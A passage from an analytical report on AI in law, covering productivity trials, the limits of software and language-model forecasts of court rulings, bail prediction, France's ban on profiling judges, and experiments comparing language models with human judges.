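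This result is consistent with the 2023 finding that the weakest students gained most, because the 2023 finding concerned work done with AI and this one concerns skill without it. A firm could see its juniors' AI-assisted drafts improve and wrongly conclude that their own skills were improving too. That mistake would matter later, when the firm needed them to review other people's drafts.

The result for juniors is less certain than the main finding. If the 91 lawyers who finished were split evenly by seniority and by access to the tool, each group had only about 23 people, too few to rule out a modest gain or loss. Nearly a third of the original 133 did not finish, and the results would overstate the tool's benefits if lawyers who disliked it were more likely to leave. Google also paid for the study and was a client of the participating firms.

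In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 legal aid workers, who provide free help to clients who cannot afford a lawyer, up to two months of paid AI tools. Ninety per cent said they had become more productive, but everyone got the tools, so the study had no comparison group without AI. It randomised only extra support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues. Of those who received the support, 88% reported a positive effect, compared with 62% of the rest, as Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* noted. People who received personal help may feel obliged to say it worked, but the 26-point gap suggests that firms get less from AI if they buy the software without helping staff learn to use it.

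### Smaller savings than the exposure scores imply

The largest time saving reported for any task in these trials was 37%. The exposure ratings set a threshold of halving the time a task takes, so on this evidence none of the tasks would meet it, even though writing briefs has the top score in the newest ratings. The lawyer in the earlier example spent 45% of the week on briefs and summaries. Saving 30% of that time would free about five and a half hours in a 40-hour week, which is useful but far too little to replace a lawyer.

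AI probably saves more time now than it did in the student trials. Those trials used models from 2023 to 2025, which are now well behind the best, and the students directed a chatbot or read a tool's recommendations. None of them handed a whole assignment to an agent. A 2026 agent might produce a complete memo in minutes, and nearly all the remaining work would be checking it.

The trials provide the least evidence about checking. The students' times include whatever checking they chose to do, but the 11 fabrications in the o1-preview work show that some of them stopped too early. The times also exclude review by a second reader. If a memo takes five hours without AI and a model saves 28%, the saving is 84 minutes. A partner who no longer trusts the citations and verifies twelve of them at seven minutes each would use up all of that time. Links to the exact page, as in the Los Angeles tool,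 might save more time in checking than a better draft would.

AI could help more or less on longer matters than it did in the trials. An associate who has worked on the compressor case for a year knows things about the witnesses and the client that aren't in any model's input, but also has far more documents to search than the five sources the Minnesota students received. Graders also see only the document, not how well it holds up years later. Patent drafting is one of the few areas where researchers could follow the work to its outcome, because an examiner eventually accepts or rejects every claim, though that usually takes much longer than three months.

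## Predicting how cases will end

Clients pay partners for forecasts of how a case will end as well as for documents. The refrigerator maker needs a forecast before it sues the compressor supplier, and another each time the supplier offers to settle. Insurers use forecasts to decide how much to set aside for a claim. Litigation funders, who pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of any winnings, use them to decide which claims to back. Forecasts are easier to grade than most legal work because they can be checked against the result once the case ends, but many of the accuracy figures for legal prediction software come from studies that did not make forecasts.

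### How well lawyers predict their own cases

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, followed 481 lawyers in 44 American states. Each lawyer chose a case likely to reach trial within six to twelve months, named the minimum result that would count as a win, and estimated the chance of getting at least that. The researchers called the lawyers back after their cases ended.

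The lawyers in UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* were overconfident. Those who put their chances of meeting their goal at 86% to 100% met it only 70% of the time. Lawyers with more years in practice judged their chances no better than the rest. Having some of the lawyers list reasons they might fail before giving an estimate did not help.

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers have to show confidence to win and keep clients, and may come to feel it. Taking a side seems to be enough by itself to make people overconfident. In experiments, students randomly assigned to one party in a dispute also tended to overrate that party's case.

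The study may even overstate how well lawyers predict outcomes. It excluded 331 of the 859 lawyers who gave an estimate from the analysis because the court had postponed their trial beyond the end of the study. If slow cases are harder to predict, as later research suggests, this removed many of the hardest cases.

Overconfidence can change a lawyer's advice. Suppose the supplier offers $1.8 million to settle, and a trial would cost each side a further $400,000 that it could not recover. The refrigerator maker's lawyer puts the chance of winning the full $3 million at 90%:

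value of going to trial = (0.9 × $3 million) − $400,000 = $2.3 million

The lawyer should therefore advise the client to refuse the offer. But if lawyers who feel that sure win only 70% of the time, the trial is worth $1.7 million and the client should accept. Refusing is the better choice only if the probability of winning is above about 73%.

The supplier's lawyer makes the same calculation. If that lawyer gives the refrigerator maker a 50% chance of winning, the supplier expects a trial to cost it $1.9 million ($1.5 million in damages plus $400,000 in trial costs) and will not pay more than that to settle. The refrigerator maker wants at least $2.3 million, so the two go to trial and spend $800,000 between them. If both had put the chance at 70%, any settlement between $1.7 million and $2.5 million would have left both better off than a trial.

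### The US Supreme Court

Researchers have studied the US Supreme Court more than any other court, because it publishes every justice's vote and the records go back two centuries. For the term that began in October 2002, Theodore Ruger and three colleagues compared a simple statistical model's predictions with those of legal experts. According to *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026), the model used six facts about each case: which lower court it came from, the area of law, the type of party on each side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the party appealing had made a constitutional claim. The experts, 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, made their predictions before oral argument and only for cases in their own fields.

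The model predicted 75% of cases correctly, and the experts 59%. When the researchers used the majority prediction of the experts on each case, accuracy rose to 66%. But the model and the experts both predicted 67% to 68% of individual justices' votes correctly. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, explains that such a difference can arise because a forecaster can be right about most of the votes in a case and still name the wrong winner, if the errors include the justices who decide it.

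The experts' result looks worse compared with the base rate, which is how often the most common outcome occurs. The Supreme Court chooses its own cases and tends to review rulings it thinks are wrong. Feldman puts the appealing party's historical success rate at 66% or more. Someone who knew nothing about law and always predicted that party would win would probably have beaten the individual experts and at least matched their majority.

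Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published a much larger study in 2017, covering some 28,000 decisions from 1816 to 2015. They used a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. To predict each term's decisions, they trained the software only on earlier terms. It predicted about 70% of decisions and 72% of votes correctly.

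One of its inputs was the date of the Court's decision, which no lawyer knows when advising a client. Stiglitz points out that a divided court may take longer to rule, so the date is a clue to the result.

### Forecasting and reading back

A similar problem affects most research on predicting rulings from text. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained software on 584 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights about torture, fair trials and private life. The court had found a violation in half of them, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The software looked for words and phrases that were more common in one group than the other, and it classified 79% of the judgments correctly. The court's account of the facts was the most useful part of the text.

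But the court had written that account as part of its judgment. Aletras and colleagues said they were using it as a crude substitute for the applications that people send to the court, which they did not have. This matters because judges already know the result when they choose which facts to include. A judge who has ruled for the refrigerator maker will probably write that the supplier's engineers knew about the leaking seals by March, while one who has ruled for the supplier will spend more words on the maker's failure to inspect the compressors when they arrived. Software can learn to tell the two accounts apart without being able to forecast either ruling.

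Masha Medvedeva and colleagues divide this research into three tasks. In the easiest, the software finds the verdict in a text that states it. In the second, researchers remove the verdict but keep other text that the court wrote with the verdict in mind, as in the 2016 study. Only the third task is forecasting, in which the software is given only documents that existed before the decision. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict rulings, and *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports that only 12 of them, or 7%, did so.

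Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling showed in 2020 that accuracy also depends on which years the training data comes from. Their software classified judgments of the European Court of Human Rights with an average accuracy of 75% when it was trained on a random mixture of years, but only 58% to 68% when it was trained on older judgments and tested on newer ones.

Identifying the outcome of a decided case from its written ruling is useful for tasks such as sorting a large archive of old rulings by result, but not for advising a client whether to sue. The field has been slow to distinguish this task from forecasting undecided cases. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) still defines "legal judgment prediction" as working out the charge, the prison term and the relevant law from the description of facts in case documents.

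### Ordinary lawsuits

Supreme Court cases are a tiny and unusual share of litigation. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make the forecast that clients need, using 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in federal and state courts in 12 states. Each time a party or the court added a document to a case, their software estimated the chances that the plaintiff (the party that sues) would win, lose or settle.

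A language model first answered a fixed list of questions about every document and summarised it. The software then used embeddings to find the earlier cases most similar to the new one, checked how often plaintiffs had won them, and combined this with facts about the parties, the judge and the law firms. Lera and colleagues removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after that date, so that the software could not see how the case ended. The software learned from the oldest 80% of cases and made forecasts for the newest 20%.

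The software was right 61% of the time, a modest improvement on the 45% it would have scored by always answering "settlement". It missed 60% of the plaintiffs' wins. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, far more often than the lawyers who felt equally sure. But it gave probabilities that high at only about one point in twenty.

More information improved predictions less than a lawyer might expect. Forecasts were already 58% accurate with only basic facts, such as the type of case and the kinds of parties, and they did not become more certain as the case file grew. Lera and colleagues found that long cases were harder to predict from the first document onwards. They can't say whether this is because the law is unsettled or because the parties know things that are not in the court file.

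Injury claims were the easiest to predict. Disputes between companies were among the hardest, and federal cases were harder than state ones. The compressor case is a federal lawsuit between two companies, so the software would probably give the partner little more than a rough estimate of how likely each of the three outcomes is.

Settlement also affects what software can learn from past cases. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that parties go to trial when the plaintiff expects to win more than the defendant expects to lose, and the gap is larger than the amount they would save by settling. With $3 million at stake and combined trial costs of $800,000, the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning would have to be at least about 27 percentage points higher than the defendant's. Such differences are most likely when the evidence is evenly balanced, because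 sensible lawyers can then disagree about who will win. The cases that reach judgment are therefore a skewed sample, and software trained only on judgments may mislead a client whose claim is the kind that usually settles.

Lera and colleagues reduced this problem by counting settlement as an outcome, although their data still leave out disputes resolved before anyone sued. About a quarter of the most certain forecasts came from cases that later settled. The share rose to more than half at low to moderate uncertainty and fell to about a third for the least certain forecasts. This fits the theory, since there is little to bargain over when everyone knows who will win, and the two sides may see a very uncertain case too differently to agree. But Lera and colleagues warn that part of the pattern comes from how they measured uncertainty.

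A partner may need only an hour or two to estimate a client's chances, so automating the estimate would save little work directly. It could save much more by ending lawsuits early. If both sides in the compressor case trusted the same forecast of 70%, they could settle before the associates and document reviewers had billed most of their hours. So far, though, the cases that software can predict with confidence tend to be short anyway, and it does worst on long cases, which presumably produce far more billable work.

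### Language models and cases decided after their training

A language model tested on old cases may have read the rulings, or news about them, during training, a problem called leakage. One remedy is to use only cases decided after the model's training ended, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that companies publish training cutoff dates as guidance for users, and that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past them.

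Leakage can make a large difference to a model's score. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested whether models could predict which late-stage cancer trials would finish and which would stop early. Given one trial of each kind, GPT-5.5 correctly gave the higher risk to the one that stopped early about 84% of the time in the main test, but only 65% of the time for trials that ended after its training. Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Claude's score also fell, from 90% to 72%, on the same later trials, even though its training ended months after GPT-5.5's and could have included some of the results. The later trials may have been harder to predict.

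Stiglitz took more care than most to avoid leakage. He trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, on briefs, lower-court rulings and oral arguments from Supreme Court terms between 2010 and 2023, then had it forecast the term that began in October 2024, after the model's release. For comparison, he reran the two older methods and added forecasts from FantasySCOTUS, a website where people compete to predict the Court's decisions.

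| Forecaster, October 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's language model | 74% | 82% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, using only facts known at oral argument | 68% | 73% |
| Ruger and colleagues' method | 68% | 72% |
| Always guessing "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

Neither older method predicted case results better than always guessing that the Court would overturn the lower court's ruling. The language model did, and it also beat the crowd, although members of the crowd could read commentary and change their forecasts until shortly before each ruling.

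But the Court decided fewer than sixty cases that term, so the model's lead was only three or four cases over the crowd and about five over always guessing "reverse". Either lead could be luck. It would take roughly three terms of cases to show reliably that a forecaster with 82% accuracy was better than a 73% base rate. The rulings could also have leaked into the forecasts through the other, more advanced language models that Stiglitz used to extract the important points from the briefs. If any of those models had information about a ruling, it could have influenced which points they extracted.

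The model's probabilities may be more useful to a lawyer than its accuracy. On average, the chance it gave of a justice voting to reverse was within about six percentage points of how often justices did. A lawyer can use a probability like that directly in a settlement calculation. It is risky to do the same with the estimate of a lawyer who wins only 70% of the cases they give a 90% chance of winning.

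Other researchers have asked general-purpose models for forecasts without training them for the task. Stiglitz cites a 2026 paper by Amit Haim and colleagues in which such models correctly predicted between 76% and 82% of cases from the term that began in October 2023, slightly below the human crowd. That term ended in mid-2024, so the test measures forecasting only for models whose training stopped before then.

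*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual accuracy figures overstated their skill. Much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from knowing which justices are liberal and which are conservative, rather than from analysing the case. They also predicted too many splits along ideological lines, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

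A smaller experiment found the same error. In Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, the writer describes giving a popular model the briefs from the 2024–25 term. The model predicted unanimous rulings in 21% of cases, but the real figure was 42%. Models may expect too much disagreement because they learn about the Court partly from news coverage, which focuses more on its divisions than on its many unanimous rulings. In April 2026 Justice Sonia Sotomayor said that successful AI forecasts showed the justices were "way too predictable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings 'shows we're way too predictable'*. Stillwell and Harrington's results suggest that models overestimate how predictable the justices are.

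Commercial legal products have had less testing. In June 2026 the National Law Review published forecasts by CoCounsel, Harvey and LexisNexis's Protégé in Chatrie v. United States, a case about police demands for the location records of phones near a crime. All three predicted that the Supreme Court would reverse the ruling against Okello Chatrie, two of them by 5–4 and one by 7–2. After the oral argument, the Associated Press had thought the justices were inclined to side with the police. The Court then held by 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search, as Feldman reports. The products' forecasts were more accurate than the Associated Press's impression, but a rule of always predicting "reverse" would have given the same answer.

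Betting markets offer another comparison. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people wagered more than $10 million on whether President Trump's worldwide tariffs would survive in the Supreme Court. The chance of survival implied by market prices fell from about 40% before the oral argument in November 2025 to about 25% afterwards. The Court ruled against the tariffs in February 2026. One ruling cannot show whether 25% was an accurate estimate, and none of these studies compared a language model with market prices over a whole term.

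The four models that Stillwell and Harrington tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. No such test yet covers ordinary trial courts, where most clients need forecasts.

### Bail, a forecast of conduct

Some well-known research on prediction in the courts concerns what defendants will do, not how judges will rule. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used several hundred thousand New York City cases in which a judge had decided whether to release a defendant before trial. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained software to predict this from the defendant's age, criminal record and current charge.

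Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this problem by comparing judges. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the defendants lenient judges had released, whose later conduct was on record. They had the software select more of them to jail until the total share jailed matched that of the strict judges. They could then check whether the software's choices prevented more missed court dates than the strict judges' choices had.

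In simulations, software that predicts which defendants will miss court could have cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people than judges did, or jailed about 40% fewer people with no more missed dates. These estimates come from past data, not from a test in which judges used the software. Judges may also have had other aims, such as letting a parent go home to young children.

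Software trained to forecast the judges' rulings would have been far less useful here, because even a perfect version would have released and jailed the same people as the judges did, including the high-risk defendants they released by mistake. A lawyer advising a client wants to know what the judge will do, mistakes included, while a court trying to improve its bail decisions needs to know what the defendant will do. Neither kind of forecast shows how a model would rule if it had to decide the case itself.

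### France's ban on profiling judges

A lawyer may want to know how the judge assigned to a case has ruled before. In March 2019 France made it a crime to reuse the names of judges and court clerks in order to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their work. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

France was preparing to publish nearly all its court rulings online. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld the ban on profiling judges, reasoning that profiles could expose judges to pressure and encourage parties to hunt for a favourable court. Profiles can also be unfair, because French judges who sit as a panel issue a single ruling and keep their votes secret. A presiding judge's record may therefore partly reflect colleagues' views.

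Critics replied that judges exercise public power, so the public should be able to check whether they use it evenly. They also argued that the ban favours firms that often appear before the same judge, because those firms learn the judge's habits anyway, while a person with a single case could learn them only from published statistics.

How much the judge matters seems to depend on the kind of case. Lera and colleagues found that information about judges and law firms added little once the software had the facts and the results of similar cases. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) found a much larger effect in 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. The study replaced judges' names with codes to comply with French privacy law, then compared models trained on a single judge's rulings with a general model trained on the rulings of many judges.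 The best single-judge models scored about 93% on a measure that combines precision and recall. The general model scored 83%, although it was trained on at least twenty times as many rulings.

Zambrano deliberately chose an area where French law gives judges almost no fixed rules, so the effect is probably smaller elsewhere. His models also used facts from the published rulings, so they may have learned how each judge writes up a case as well as how that judge decides it, which is the reading-back problem again. One test in Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling's 2020 study avoids this problem because the software used only the surnames of the European judges. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

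Stiglitz thinks courts could control prediction without a criminal law, by deciding what information to release. A court could wait longer before announcing which judges will hear a case, or publish more of its opinions unsigned. He considers some prediction valuable, because people can follow the law only if they can tell what courts will do. He worries most that clients who rely on forecasts will settle or drop claims that would lose under current law, including the few that might have persuaded a court to change it. The French ban does little to prevent this, because software can often identify a weak claim without knowing who the judge is.

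## Experiments with AI in the place of the judge

A model that forecasts rulings only needs to match what judges do, but a model that decides cases needs to do more. Suppose the purchase contract in the compressor case caps the supplier's liability at $500,000, and enforcing the cap would leave the refrigerator maker with most of a $3 million loss. One judge might enforce the cap, and another might find a way around it. A model could reach the same result as most judges, follow the law more closely than they do, or produce rulings that the losing side accepts, any one of these without the others.

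### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026, first released in January 2025) tested a language model with an experiment that the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge played an appeals judge at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and had an hour to uphold or reverse a conviction for aiding war crimes. The file came from the case of Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, who had supplied Bosnian Serb forces. The appeal depended on whether prosecutors had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

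Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a real decision by the tribunal's appeals chamber that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, while the others received a real one that it was necessary, which favoured reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. A judge who strictly followed the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

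Posner and Saran ran each of the four versions 25 times on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model received the briefs and agreed facts in full. The precedent and the trial judgment were too long for it, so it received summaries of them. The table gives the share of convictions upheld, calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
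|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The students and GPT-4o responded to the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference to either. The judges upheld 93% of the convictions of the unsympathetic defendant and 56% of those of the sympathetic one. Precedent had no significant effect on the judges, though they upheld more convictions when it favoured reversal.

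Nearly all of the judges' apparent sympathy comes from the 40% in the first row. When precedent favoured reversal, they treated the two defendants almost alike. Each of the judges' percentages is based on about eight people on average, so a few different votes would have changed this pattern. GPT-4o followed precedent only partly, upholding 76% of convictions even when precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that it is biased towards upholding because most real appeals fail. These rulings were not plain errors, since the precedents were persuasive rather than binding, but they do not fully support the study's claim that GPT-4o "applies precedent correctly".

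Attempts to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges mostly failed. When Posner and Saran told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's good works but dismissed them. It predicted that five fictional judges with different legal philosophies would disagree about the sympathetic defendant, yet it upheld the conviction every time when told to apply such philosophies itself. The defendant's character affected its answers only when it played a scholar assessing the trial court's decision. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards ruling as the judges did, but they report that the scholar version agreed more often with convicting the sympathetic defendant, the reverse of what the judges did.

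They also reran the original experiment on six other models and at different settings. In 12 of 14 reruns the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', but some were still far from the students'. Gemini 3 Pro's rates differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points, and from the judges' by about 60. A few newer models did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising the file had hidden the sympathetic details from GPT-4o, but those details were in the briefs and agreed facts, which it had received in full, so the different responses probably come from differences between the models themselves.

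### A car accident and a cap on damages

*Silicon Formalism*, the follow-up by Posner and Saran (2026), used a case more typical of an American judge's work than a war crimes appeal. Spamann and Daniel Klerman had earlier given the same case to 61 federal judges. A passenger badly hurt in a car crash sues the driver, a friend, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Nebraska law allows the full amount, while Kansas law caps it at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

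Half the versions put the judge in Wyoming, where courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The other half put the judge in South Dakota, where courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied which state was the site of the accident and which was the parties' home, and whether the passenger or the driver was more likeable.

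| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4.1 | 50% |

With two states' laws to choose from, the judges were right about as often as if they had guessed. Sympathy had no significant effect on them this time, so it does not explain their errors. They seem to have disliked the cap in Kansas law, which they chose in 31% of cases although it was correct in 46%. They avoided it more under South Dakota's standard than under Wyoming's rule.

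Posner and Saran doubt that all of these rulings were errors. Under South Dakota's standard, judges weigh several connections, including where the injury happened, so a judge who chose the accident state may have used discretion that the law allows. Wyoming's rule does not allow this discretion. With each version of the case weighted equally, judges followed Wyoming's rule about 77% of the time, compared with 45% for South Dakota's standard. The overall figure of 52% is lower than the average of these two because more judges received the versions with low scores. The models' lead is therefore smaller when the legal answer is beyond dispute, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro still did better than the judges.

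The judges also had only 50 minutes, with no law clerk or colleagues to consult. The most common mistake was to mix up where the passenger lived, which a law clerk would probably have caught. The experiment is good evidence that a 2025 model can apply a stated rule to settled facts without losing track of details in the file. It is much weaker evidence of how a model compares with a judge's chambers working normally.

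### Sentences close to the average

Criminal sentencing usually has no single correct answer, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of the judges' sentences as its benchmark. Every model tested came closer to that average than the judges did. The researchers concluded that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose five judges give the same offender 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months. The average is 24, and their sentences differ from it by 7.2 months on average. A model that gives 30 months is off by only 6, so it scores better than the judges as a group, even though one of them gave the same sentence. Staying close to the average shows that a model is not erratic, which matters to a defendant who might otherwise draw the harshest judge. But if all five judges are too harsh, the average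 is too.

### When judges get advice from software

Courts are more likely to give judges an AI adviser than to replace them, so it matters how often judges defer to the advice. Most of the evidence concerns older software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, where software recommended alternatives to jail, such as probation, for low-risk offenders. The recommendations raised the likelihood of avoiding jail by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, but racial bias persisted.

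Albright's study of bail in Kentucky found that a lenient recommendation from software made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright argues that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the software if a released defendant causes trouble. In Virginia, however, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that judges systematically departed from the state's scores, which would have meant longer sentences for young people.

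The largest trial of a language model in courts took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the third got only the general course. JudgeGPT is a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that retrieves Pakistani rulings and statutes. Judges trained on the tool sent it about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for judges who had the tool but took only the general course.

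Court records were available by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts with different shares of trained judges. They estimate that a district where 20% of judges had the tool and the training resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and that appeals per case fell very slightly.

An increase that large is hard to believe. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each would have had to resolve about 32% more cases. The judges reported deciding 115 cases a month, so this would be more than 400 extra cases a year each, or about two for every prompt they sent. Perhaps the training helped in other ways, or the districts with more trained judges were improving anyway. The data cover only one year after the training began, and the study randomly assigned judges to groups but not to districts.

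The results on written opinions are based on the judges' own writing and are easier to accept. A GPT model compared opinions that each judge wrote before and after the experiment, without labels showing which came first. It chose the later opinion about 59% of the time for judges with the tool and training, and 42% of the time for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

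Judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, so the trial can't show how often they would accept a recommended verdict. To measure that, researchers would have to give judges advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong and count how often they follow it. The closest result so far is from the Los Angeles trial of default judgments, in which law students caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the way a tool presents its answers affects how critically judges read them. For now, few American judges are exposed to this risk, if they describe their habits accurately. In a survey reported in Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, fewer than 5% of the federal judges who use AI said they mainly used it to inform or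 make decisions.

### Whether people would accept the ruling

People obey courts partly because they think the procedure is fair, so an accurate AI judge could still do harm if nobody trusted it. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia had members of the public rate the fairness of legal proceedings led by a human or an AI judge. People rated the human-led proceedings as fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision people could understand, and in some comparisons people rated an AI judge with these features about as fair as a human judge without them. People seemed to prefer human judges mostly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they felt that only a human can listen.

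If so, the preference could fade as people learn what models can do. It could also harden after one well-publicised mistake.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had seen an algorithm's recommendation and could overrule it. Giving a human the final say removed at least some of the fairness gap between human and algorithmic decisions. This is encouraging for courts that want to use AI as an adviser, but there is a danger that a human signature may reassure people even when the human almost always accepts the recommendation.

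All of these participants were assessing a stranger's case. Someone who has just lost custody of a child because of an AI's ruling may feel very differently from these participants, who only read a paragraph about one.

### The case for AI judges

Supporters of AI judges start from the principle that courts should decide like cases alike. They argue that human judges often fail to do this, while a model can do it quickly and without being swayed by irrelevant factors. Few people reject the principle, and the experiments test parts of the other claims.

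The car accident case is the best evidence on consistency. Judges given the same file disagreed, while GPT-5 gave the right answer in all 200 runs. But when Posner and Saran repeated the war crimes experiment on GPT-4o with the same settings, 24 of its 100 rulings changed. Models also disagree with one another, so the injured passenger could win or lose $500,000 depending on which one the court used. A court system could remove most of this variation by requiring everyone to use the same version, but then a single model would be judging cases for the whole country.

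Speed matters most where judges are scarce. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and a backlog of more than two million cases. A decent ruling this month may be worth more to a tenant or a small trader than an excellent one in six years. However, much of the delay in a lawsuit comes before the ruling, while the parties gather evidence and the court hears witnesses. Both of Posner and Saran's experiments started from settled facts, so their results suggest that AI could produce rulings quickly but don't show whether it could shorten these earlier stages.

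The evidence is mixed on whether models are free of irrelevant influences. The parties' characters did not affect the decisions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, but they did affect Llama 4 Scout's in the war crimes case. Judges were also unaffected by them in the car accident case. Models also have weaknesses that judges mostly lack. Posner and Saran cite research by Waldon and colleagues in which small changes in wording markedly changed models' answers to legal questions. A law firm that learned which phrases sway a model could use them in every brief.

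### The case against

One objection is that a good judge sometimes departs from a rule. On this view, which legal scholars associate with legal realism, the judges who avoided the damages cap were doing justice to a badly injured woman. The law even changed in the direction they favored after the experiment, when the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019. But applying Nebraska law would have cost the driver roughly $375,000 of his own money, and he was entitled to rely on the rule too. The Kansas court also changed the law openly and gave its reasons, while a trial judge who quietly applies the wrong state's law helps one plaintiff and leaves the cap in place for everyone else.

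The experiments show that judges depart from rules, but not whether the departures are wise. Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o is the worse judge because it ruled like a law student, and nobody wants law students as judges. This argument is weak because students might be bad at assessing witnesses or running a courtroom and still be better than tired professionals at following a precedent.

Another objection is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner named this as one of three main obstacles to replacing judges. When told to rule as a realist, GPT-4o upheld the conviction again and merely added policy arguments for it. But this objection also applies to people. None of the judges in the war crimes case mentioned sympathy, and few of those in the car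 accident case mentioned the cap's effect on the victim. A model is at least easier to test, since anyone with access can change one fact and run the case again a hundred times, which no judge would agree to do.

Repeated errors are a more serious worry. GPT-4.1 always followed South Dakota's standard and never followed Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the parties lived. At the experiment's error rates, judges would get about 230 of 1,000 such Wyoming cases wrong, GPT-5 none and GPT-4.1 all 1,000. Supporters can reply that an error this regular is easy to find before a court adopts the model, and that one correction fixes every later case. This reply only covers errors that somebody thinks to test for. Appeals could catch others, as long as the appeal court doesn't rely on the same model.

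The last objection is that somebody has to answer for a decision. Voters and politicians can influence who becomes a judge, higher courts can criticise a judge by name, and a judge who takes bribes can go to prison. Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This objection would apply even to a model that never made a mistake, so experiments on accuracy can't resolve it. The objection is weaker in private arbitration, where both sides can agree in advance to accept a machine's ruling.

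The usual reply is to keep a human in charge. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a system in which a model helps write the judgment while the judge keeps control and responsibility. Posner and Saran would allow AI to decide some low-stakes disputes with mechanical rules, subject to human review. Both arrangements depend on the judge being willing and able to disagree with the draft. In the car accident case, the judge would have to read the file closely enough to notice where the passenger lived, which would take up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

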